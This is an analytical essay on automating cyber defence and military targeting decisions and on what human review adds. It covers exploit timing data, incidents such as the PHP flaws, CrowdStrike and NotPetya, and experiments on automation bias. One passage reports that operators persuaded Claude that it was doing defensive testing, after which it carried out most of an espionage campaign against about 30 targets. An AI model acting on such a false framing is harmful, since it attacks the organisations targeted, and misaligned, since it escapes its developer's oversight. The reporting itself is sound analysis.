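Even an imperfect critic could save a lot of work. Suppose that ten of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that the critic flags eight of them along with 10 per cent of the good ones. People could resolve the 107 flags in under 54 hours at half an hour each, compared with 500 hours for checking every nomination. Two wrong targets would still get through. Analysts might also miss errors they would otherwise have caught if they took the absence of a flag as permission to skip their own check, an assumption that staff at Central Command reportedly made about Maven.

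The critic also needs information that the nominating system lacks. If it had read only the main database, it would have found the Minab site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility and raised no objection. To object, it would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, a recent image, or a map showing schools. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told AP that the military's lists of protected sites were known to be out of date, and that cuts had stopped his office's work on updating them. Connecting those databases and keeping them current needs little AI, and would probably have done more to protect the children in Minab than a better model.

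A critic must be able to delay a strike as well. Most designs leave the alert on a screen where a busy officer can dismiss it, which is apparently what happened with the warnings about old intelligence. For a fixed target, the software could hold the nomination until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded why the strike should go ahead. For a launcher about to drive away, an automatic hold might let it escape, so the commander would need a way to override the hold.

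## Cyber attack and defence at machine speed

A command to attack a computer network can cross the world in a fraction of a second, so the defender's decision time depends on how long an intruder needs to find a way in and then spread. Some of that work takes months and some takes seconds, and people who argue for automatic defence tend to cite the steps that take seconds.

### The steps of an intrusion

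In outline, an intrusion goes like this:

1. Somebody finds a flaw in a piece of software. Normally the maker publishes a description and a fix, or patch, together.
2. An attacker gets into one computer by using the flaw on a machine that nobody has patched, by using a stolen password, or by tricking an employee over the phone.
3. The attacker moves from there to other computers and looks for accounts with more authority.
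4. The attacker steals data, locks it up for ransom, destroys it, or stays quiet and keeps watching.

Time to exploit is the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack that uses it, which is how long defenders have to install the patch. If the first attack comes before publication, the time to exploit is negative and the flaw is a zero-day. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second computer, and it limits how long defenders have to contain the intruder.

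### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Published figures for the time to exploit range from minus seven days to 80 days, even though all of them describe 2025 or 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the lowest, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Zero Day Clock, a tracking website run by security researchers, puts the figure near zero in its *Methodology*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, gives the highest.

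| Source | Flaws counted | Measured from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Flaws that attackers used in 2025 | Release of the patch | Mean of −7 days (an estimate) |
| Zero Day Clock | 44 exploited flaws with 2026 catalogue numbers | Publication | Median of 0 days, mean of 2.4 |
| Garrity | 495 flaws of any age, newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 | Publication | Median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |

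Much of the gap between the Clock and Garrity comes from which flaws they count. Garrity includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting only this year. The Clock groups flaws by the year in their catalogue number, and its figures were last checked on 11 May, so its 2026 group could contain only flaws that attackers had exploited within about four months, not those they would exploit later.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose attackers' habits never change, and of 100 flaws published on 1 January, they exploit 30 that same day and the other 70 at a steady rate of one every ten days. Once all 100 have been exploited, the median time to exploitation is about 200 days. But a count on 11 May would include only the 30 immediate cases and 13 later ones, giving a median of zero and 70 per cent zero-days. The Clock's figures for 2026 were similar, with a median of zero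 and 68 per cent zero-days. Its mean of 2.4 days is well below the 21 days in the example, though, so attackers may well be speeding up too.

The Clock's figures for its early years probably err in the opposite direction. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, opened its catalogue of exploited flaws only in November 2021, so the first recorded attack on a 2018 flaw may be dated years after the real one. Both errors exaggerate the fall in the Clock's median, from 771 days for 2018 to zero for 2025. A fall is believable, since Garrity's median also dropped by a third, but one this steep is much less so.

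jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) adds that the site gives two definitions of its own measure, one ending when attackers use a flaw and one when a working exploit becomes available. The critic, who works on a competing commercial database, also notes that the Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024 where that database had 89. Google's threat researchers, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counted 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, below their record of 100 in 2023.

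The most alarming numbers are projections. The Clock forecasts that the mean time to exploit will reach one hour late in 2026 and one minute by 2028, according to The Cipher Brief, while Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) puts the one-hour mark in 2027. These dates extend a curve whose early part rests on little data. They are also odd because time to exploit can be negative. Mandiant's mean already is, so one minute would be a slowdown on that measure.

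Counts of fast attacks also differ. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws rose 45 per cent in six months. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), which counts only serious new flaws, reports that the number confirmed as exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

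Attackers only ever use one or two per cent of flaws, but they use some of those almost at once. Garrity found that attackers had used 23 per cent of the 495 flaws he studied by the day of publication. Faster patching can't prevent those attacks, so defenders have to catch the intruders afterwards. For the remaining flaws, it is hard to predict which ones attackers will use. CISA now tells federal agencies to patch the riskiest within three days, which is fast for government agencies but far slower than machine speed.

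### After the first computer

The case for automation is stronger once an intruder is inside. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, about 19 minutes less than the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells software that detects intruders, and the average can include only intruders who reached a second system, but the company sees intrusions across many customers.

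The formula for missiles carries over to networks:

decision time = breakout time − time to detect − time to cut the computer off

If detection takes ten minutes and cutting off the computer takes one, the average intruder leaves an analyst 18 minutes to review alerts. An analyst who needs six minutes per alert can deal with three in that time and would answer a fourth too late. The 27-second intruder leaves no time for review.

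Often one group of criminals breaks into a network and another does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure doesn't measure how long attackers take to work through a network. The hand-off is so fast because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises treating a minor malware alert as the start of a serious intrusion.

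Spies tend to stay hidden longer than other intruders. In Mandiant's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11, but the median in espionage cases was 122 days. This may matter more for a military network than the criminals' speed, because an intruder who got in four months ago can choose when to act. Searching old logs helps against such an intruder, while reacting faster on the day of the attack mostly doesn't.

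### What AI has changed for attackers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its model Claude. Anthropic's report that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

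At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace no human team could match. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. They also stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

Anthropic is describing misuse of its own product and gave outsiders little technical evidence to check, but it could read the model's activity directly, which few intrusion investigators can do. The percentage measures the share of the work, not of the judgment. These attackers kept a person at the important steps, presumably because they found one useful there. This counts against the claim that a defender who keeps a human reviewer is bound to lose.

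Models have improved a great deal since then. According to Anthropic, as reported by The Cipher Brief, the 2026 Mythos preview can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. Earlier that year, Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which had survived decades of expert review. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker caught with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

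Little of this ability has shown up in recorded attacks. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the rate for all flaws. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with Mythos. Garrity could link 126 of them to published flaws, and attackers had used one of those.

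Garrity concludes that people have overhyped the danger. The numbers support a narrower conclusion, because they cover flaws that defenders found and reported, which are the most likely to have a patch. A flaw that an attacker's model finds does not enter the data until somebody catches the attacker. Kutscher's judgment about 2025 is better evidence on that point, because Mandiant investigates break-ins whatever their cause. He attributed the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures and did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. However, his judgment covers a period before Mythos.

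VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025, a 16.5 per cent rise in coverage over the year before. It linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

### The PHP emergency

The best recent test of these fears came in October 2026. Researchers at the security company Calif, using AI tools that included Mythos, had found a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. The flaw could let a stranger take over a server, and a second flaw followed. OpenAI independently identified the first flaw's cause on the day Calif reported it, according to @IT's Japanese article *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026). AI also helped to check the reports and reproduce the attacks, while people judged the reports and decided on the fix.

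PHP's developers planned a coordinated release, but news of it leaked on 20 October, so they brought it forward to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. On the evening of the 20th, Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack. *PHP2Shell* (2026), by Fastly, a company that carries and filters web traffic, records the first scanning tool named after the flaws at 03:59 on the 21st, ten hours before the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a competitor of Fastly, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

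Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 26 October, five days after the patch. The time to exploit is therefore either minus four or plus five days, depending on the date chosen, and neither figure shows whether an attack worked.

Most of the attacks didn't work. Amazon warned soon after the release that attackers were exploiting the flaws at scale, but it and other companies had recorded many attempts and little sign that they succeeded. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) still counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attack that works in a laboratory has to be adapted to each server's build of the software, and much of the AI-generated attack code in circulation came from people who could not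 make it work.

Still, one break-in was serious. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Dream that attackers found 240 vulnerable firewalls in four countries, got into 24 of them and reached the internal login systems of an organisation linked to the US government. The attackers had AI coding tools installed. Some thefts may never be detected, because one form of the attack only reads a server's memory and leaves no malicious program behind.

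### Blocking, isolating and patching

Defenders can automatically block suspicious traffic, isolate a computer, patch it, or disrupt the attacker's systems. If the alarm is false, each response does more damage than the one before it.

Blocking is the easiest defensive action to hand to a machine. If a website receives ten million legitimate requests a day and a rule wrongly refuses one in 100,000, it turns away 100 visitors, and removing the rule lets them back in. Even so, it is good practice to monitor a new rule before letting it block traffic. The traffic-filtering company Akamai had its PHP rule raising alerts by the time of disclosure, then tuned it and switched it to blocking in less than four hours (Chik 2026, *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell*). The tuning mattered because much of the suspicious traffic was friendly. Fastly found that about a third of it was labelled as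 defensive scanning, though anyone can add that label to a request.

Blocking can irreversibly reveal a secret flaw to attackers. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* (2026) argues that a large network's new rule shows attackers what the rule detects, so using it before disclosure gives away the flaw while most defenders still have no patch. Fastly was criticising a competitor, but the mechanism is real enough, and it is a reason against blocking automatically as soon as a company learns of a secret flaw.

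Automatic isolation, which cuts a suspect computer off from the network, works well because a person can check the decision afterwards. A hypothetical company has 10,000 computers, a detector that raises a false alarm on one computer in 1,000 each day, and one real intrusion a month. The detector would wrongly isolate about 300 computers for each real intrusion. If each wrongful isolation costs half a day's work, say $200, the false alarms cost $60,000 a month, and stopping one ransomware attack early could easily be worth more. If a technician reconnects each wrongly isolated computer within ten minutes, the monthly cost falls to a few thousand dollars.

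Isolating a server that runs a hospital's records or passes radar tracks to an air defence battery is riskier, because a patient could be harmed or a missile could get through in the minutes it takes to reconnect it. An attacker who learns what triggers the isolation could also use it to make the defender shut down its own network. A sensible company or army would let the detector isolate laptops on its own but require human approval before it isolates those servers.

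People also isolate systems too much. During the PHP emergency, Britain's cyber agency advised anyone who could not patch to go offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its guidance. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in and then withdrew the report, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* (2026). The American company Palo Alto Networks also retracted a claim that attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government.

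A bad patch can break whatever depends on the software. A developer had noticed signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024, as @IT recounts, but the possible fixes could have broken existing programs or made websites easier to knock offline. Nobody had shown a practical attack, and the developers could not agree. After Calif's report, they still needed 71 days to release a patch. The team had also dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July, which left it little time to think, and faster discovery made that worse.

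Many operators were also slow to install the finished patch. Nearly a week later, only about a quarter of the PHP services that reveal their version were running a fixed one, and 32.5 million were not, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Self-reported versions are often wrong, but probably not often enough to change the overall finding. Automatic installation would have closed most of those holes within hours. It would not have recovered anything already stolen, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the attackers mostly wanted passwords and keys.

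### Contests between machines

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has twice held contests to see whether machines could find and fix software flaws by themselves. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven computers attacked one another's programs and repaired their own with no human help. A machine lost points if its repairs broke a program or slowed it down. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won $2 million, although a fault kept it from working properly for part of the contest. It had already built up a lead, and leaving a working program alone often scored better than repairing it badly.

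Mayhem then entered a contest against human hackers and finished last of 15 teams, though it was ahead of some of them for a while. The programs in DARPA's contest ran on an operating system with seven basic operations, whereas an ordinary one has hundreds. DARPA's contest showed that the whole cycle could run without people, though on software far simpler than any that people use.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven finalists searched real open-source software for planted flaws and could use large language models. They found 54 planted flaws across 54 million lines of code and patched 43, up from 22 found and 15 patched in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost at about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group led from Georgia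 Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

The 45 minutes in the contest and the 71 days that PHP took cover different work. The contest accepted a patch if it removed the flaw and the program still passed its tests. PHP's developers also worried about breaking programs that other people had written and no test covered. Machines can probably write most patches in time, and the slow part will be finding out what a patch breaks.

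Researchers have also used trial and error to train software to defend a whole network. In 2023 a team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, reported that software trained this way stopped 95 per cent of moderately sophisticated attacks on a simulated network before they reached their goal, and 84 per cent of the most sophisticated. It had stopped only 57 per cent of the most sophisticated attacks by their midpoint.

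These results depend on the simulation. In a 2022 contest that the United States and its allies ran under the name CAGE, a defender lost one point for wiping and restoring a computer and ten points if the attacker disrupted the main operational server. A program trained on this scoring learns to accept nine needless restorations to prevent one disruption. The designer chose that ratio, and the program has no other information about how much harm a false alarm does. The ratio may suit an office, but the right one for a warship or a power station would be quite different.

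Wolk and colleagues, whose defender came second in that contest, tested their own work under changed conditions in *Beyond CAGE* (2022). Every version did worse on networks it had not trained on. Every version also did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though that attacker's strategy was less efficient than those in training. This result is more informative than the contest score because a real enemy will choose the unfamiliar strategy. Newer models may generalise better, but this is still the right way to test them.

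### Errors that spread at machine speed

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent an update to its security software on customers' Windows computers, a file describing new attack behaviour to look for. The software expected 20 pieces of input and the file called for a 21st, so the software read memory it should not have and crashed the computer, which crashed again each time it restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed, an average of more than 100,000 a minute.

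Withdrawing the file did not repair those computers, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and hospitals and emergency call centres also lost systems. Many customers had chosen to receive new versions of the program late, as a precaution, but that setting did not apply to this kind of file. CrowdStrike sent such files to everyone quickly to keep up with attackers.

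If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and protection for the other 99 per cent would have been delayed by an hour. That is longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but breakout time concerns an intruder already inside a particular network. A new description of attack behaviour rarely has to reach every computer within the hour. The deadline was therefore largely CrowdStrike's own choice, and the company has since introduced staged releases.

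NotPetya, the most destructive cyber attack on record, is both a strong argument for automatic defence and a warning about automation. On 27 June 2017, attackers released it through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. The United States and Britain later identified them as Russian military hackers. The malware spread from computer to computer by itself and scrambled their data beyond recovery. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, too fast for an analyst to approve a response.

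No one could recall NotPetya once it was released. It reached the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used no AI or sophisticated decision-making. Its makers designed it to spread to any computer it could reach, and companies with a Ukrainian office had connected that office to the rest of their networks.

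Microsoft patched the flaw three months before NotPetya exploited it, which favours automatic patching. But NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to get into patched ones, so some networks needed isolation as well. NotPetya had also first arrived through an update, and a similar attack happened on the day of the PHP release. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece describes a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, that appeared that day and stole passwords and keys. A company that automatically installed the newest version of everything would have received both the PHP fix and the malicious LiteLLM. Checking who signed an update does not help if attackers control the supplier, but waiting a day or two to install updates that fix nothing urgent often would.

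### Striking back at the attacker

Disrupting the attacker's own systems is the last of the four responses, and the hardest to undo. The target belongs to someone else, often another victim. In 2014 Microsoft got a court order to take over internet addresses that criminals were using through a company called No-IP. Lawyers and a judge had reviewed the plan beforehand, but by No-IP's count it cut off about 1.8 million legitimate customers.

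In the same year Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor, told *Wired* about an agency programme called MonsterMind that was meant to detect attacks and fire back automatically. He worried that an attacker could route an attack through an innocent country. The agency never confirmed the programme, but any system that fires back automatically would face the same risk, because attackers commonly work from computers they have broken into.

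Attackers also leave false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged traces that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that a Russian group had been working through the servers and tools of Iranian hackers. An automatic response might have struck Iran. In the October 2026 firewall case, Dream suspected China because of the language of the attackers' AI prompts, their working hours and their choice of countries. These clues fit China, but a careful impostor could fake them.

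If a system identified attackers correctly 95 per cent of the time and struck back 100 times a year, it would hit the wrong party about five times. This assumes the errors are random, but a third country that wanted two others to fight would try to cause such errors deliberately, and a predictable automatic response would help it.

Speed is also a weaker reason for automating strikes on an attacker's server than for automating anything else on the list. Blocking and isolation stop an intruder from spreading, but knocking out the attacker's server may not, because criminals now install their tools during the break-in, and NotPetya needed no instructions once released. There are exceptions, such as a server that is directing a flood of traffic at a hospital, but defenders can usually block the flood while somebody finds out who owns the server. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons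 exempts cyber weapons, so limits on automatic strikes have to come from elsewhere.

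## What a human check adds and what it costs

Armed forces usually answer worries about machine errors by promising that a person will check what the machine proposes. The essay in The Cipher Brief that favours faster cyber defence raises the question of what that person does. Independently repeating the machine's work uses up most of the time the machine saved, but a reviewer who doesn't do this adds little.

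The dilemma is weaker when checking an answer takes much less time than finding it, as with a mislabelled vehicle in an image. A language model's summary makes it worse, because a reviewer has to compare the summary with the original sources. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people short of time will find AI recommendations hard to verify independently.

The Cipher Brief's author accepts that reviewers catch real errors in some settings, including obvious ones that machines are bad at recognising, and that their corrections help train the next version of the software, but thinks such errors are becoming rarer. The value of a check therefore depends on quantities that are measurable in principle, such as how often reviewers catch errors.

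### When a check is worth making

Suppose a machine proposes an engagement and a reviewer either allows or vetoes it. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

- p is the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong.
- c is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches.
- W is the harm done by a wrong engagement.
- d is the added chance of losing a genuine target, or of letting a missile through, because the check takes time.
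- f is the share of genuine targets that the reviewer vetoes by mistake.
- L is the loss from a missed engagement.

The check is worth making when

p × c × W > (1 − p) × (d + f) × L

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. The formula adds mistaken vetoes to the earlier one for fleeting targets, and L now stands for a loss instead of a length of time. In the table, W and L are scaled so that 1 is the value of destroying an ordinary planned target.

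| Case | p | c | W | d | f | L | Harm prevented | Loss caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | 0.01 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.4 | about 63 |
| Planned strike | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | about 0.06 |
| Mobile launcher near houses | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

In the missile case, automatic fire is better than human review even if the reviewer catches every error and never vetoes firing at a real missile, because the review would prevent a harm of 2 and cause a loss of about 59 through delay. Hawley, who is otherwise wary of automatic fire, agrees that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles requires it, because crews who supervise too closely can be overwhelmed.

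The result reverses only if the crew has enough time to check without causing a delay and there are also enough friendly aircraft in the sky that the machine is wrong more often. If d falls to zero, c rises to 0.5 and p rises to 0.1, the check prevents a harm of 10 and causes a loss of 3.6. These conditions are closer to those the Patriot crews faced in 2003.

For the planned strike, the check is no longer worthwhile if the reviewer catches fewer than about one wrong target in 80, as might happen when someone approves a long list without reading it. The same is true if the machine errs less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, or if missing the target would do about 40 times as much harm as assumed, as it might with a launcher about to fire at a city.

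The reviewer's accuracy matters most for the mobile launcher near houses. With these numbers, the commander should skip the check if the reviewer catches half of the errors and require it if the reviewer catches more than 72 per cent.

Choosing the values of W and L is a moral and political judgment as much as a military one. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that the balance between missed threats and unintended harm "must be a prior decision" that reflects doctrine, law and the rules of engagement. Otherwise two reviewers with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions because one privately cares more about missing a target. Writing the balance down would also let lawyers and politicians object to it before anyone fires.

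### How many errors reviewers catch

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, did much of the early work on automation bias in weapons control. In an experiment on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles, she found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and that the decision aid could encourage automation bias. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, then tested whether people planning Tomahawk strikes would rely on software more when short of time. They used it significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change by a statistically significant amount. Because the study measured how much people used the tool, it offers only indirect evidence of how often they miss its mistakes.

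*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using features such as the shape of its tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was randomly correct or incorrect, and the participant could then change their answer.

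With an AI adviser, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants had answered an average of only 2.65 of five practice questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Half of the advice was also correct, so switching did not always mean being misled.

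Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task and background in AI.

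The cadets probably did not catch all of the other 92 per cent, because a reviewer who has already made the same mistake as the AI has no reason to change answers and lets the error through. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice questions right and the public 52 per cent. If they did as well in the real rounds, the cadets would have reached the right answer in roughly 69 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the public in 34 per cent. Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

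The same experiment probably does not give a usable value for f, the rate of mistaken vetoes. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Since half of the advice was correct, this would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues probably count people as following advice only if they switch, so anyone who had the right answer from the start would count as rejecting advice that agreed with them. The number of trials is also about what one would expect if the analysis included those people.

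The cadets' advantage over the public may not be due to training alone. They were volunteers earning a little course credit, they took the survey three years after the public did, and they may be a more careful group. They were also students identifying drawings of aircraft, with nobody's life at stake.

Higher stakes may not make people better at catching errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer over their decisions but deferred more to an AI that was wrong, although the increase in deference was a trend and not a firm result. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested experienced tutors and lay people on teaching decisions without time pressure. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the lay people 75.5 per cent. That puts c at about a third for the tutors and a quarter for the lay people. Some of them would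 have been wrong anyway, but participants who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better.

These results suggest that c lies between 25 and 70 per cent, depending on the task and the reviewer. Checking the planned strike in the table is justified anywhere in that range, but checking the launcher never quite is. None of the experiments involved a real target file, so the range is only a rough guide.

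### What time pressure does to a reviewer

Many researchers treat it as settled that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies, from 1993 to 2025, as robust evidence for this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured reliance on AI advice in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average for 28 participants was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a difference of about half a standard deviation that is unlikely to be due to chance.

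This shift is fairly small. If the share of errors caught fell in proportion to the weight people gave their own judgment, a c of 0.5 would become 0.44, which would not change the answer for any case in the table. Severe time pressure presumably does more harm by leaving the reviewer no time to look at the evidence.

More time does not always make people rely less on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. Considering advice also takes time. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy.

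A crew on watch may wait for days, much longer than a laboratory session lasts. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, Vane worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

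Hawley writes that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works and stepping in when it fails. They lose track of what is happening and then have no time to work it out again. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require. This is one specialist's judgment, not a controlled study, but he had raised the same concerns in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in 2003.

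This is a problem for the model, which treats p and c as separate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. If the machine's error rate in the planned-strike case fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and reviewers relaxed until they caught only a tenth of the errors, the check would on average prevent a harm of 0.05 and cause a loss of 0.07, so it would no longer be worth making.

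Dropping the check would still be risky, because the value of 50 for W is an average and some mistakes are far worse. If one of the machine's rare remaining errors is to target an occupied school, W might be in the thousands, and a check that hardly ever finds anything could still be worth making. But reviewers would have to search hundreds of correct targets for one wrong one, and Hawley's experience suggests that people are worst at this kind of task.

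Evidence from real targeting is scarce and disputed. In the best-known example, an officer said he spent 20 seconds on each man that Lavender listed. Kahn and colleagues, citing Washington Post reporting, think that the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If so, more careful review would have done little good, because the commanders had already decided how much error to allow.

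### The triage trap

Reviewers can only reject what they are shown. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes how software can settle a decision before the commander considers it. The software searches the data, ranks what it finds and displays the top of the list, so whatever it leaves out never becomes an option.

Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander sees one target and has only to approve it. Teaching commanders to be sceptical helps with automation bias but does much less here, since a sceptic still cannot choose an option that is not on the screen.

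Suppose that 100 courses of action are possible and that the software displays five, which include the best one 60 per cent of the time. A commander who picks the best of the five nine times in ten will choose the best overall 54 per cent of the time. Training the commander to always pick the best of the five would add only six percentage points, while improving the list could add up to 36.

The system may leave out the option not to strike, or another explanation of what a building is. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or their own uncertainty, even when this takes longer. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens by quoting Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions", but this assurance applies only to the last step.

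Commanders have always depended on other people to sort their options. A 2022 E-International Relations article describes the decision support matrix, in effect a spreadsheet, in which US Army and Marine staffs list the events they expect in an operation and the response to each. The article argues that a military decision is the result of a long process, so adding AI at any point can change the decision.

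A human staff can set the same trap, but a commander can ask a staff officer what the staff rejected and why, and officers in different headquarters tend to have different blind spots. If every headquarters uses the same software, all of them will overlook the same things, and an enemy can learn what those are. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in which one side directed strikes at decoys and lost about half its force, though he admits the details are thin.

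In an American exercise, an AI system was watching a hotel's cameras for a particular person. The person left by a side exit with their head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the software gave that camera's feed a low priority. When another sensor later suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised their walk. The analyst could recover from the mistake because the raw footage was still available and a second sensor had contradicted the first.

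### People also make mistakes under pressure

Advocates of automation reply that people are unreliable in the conditions where a check would matter. Ramos (2026) gives an example from his own service in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

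Ramos had three reports that agreed, and he was not accepting a machine's output. If each kind of report were wrong one time in ten and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in 1,000. But the snipers and the machine gunners were looking at the same hillside, and the intercepts had already led everyone to expect an enemy there. When reports share a cause like this, three that agree may be little more reliable than one.

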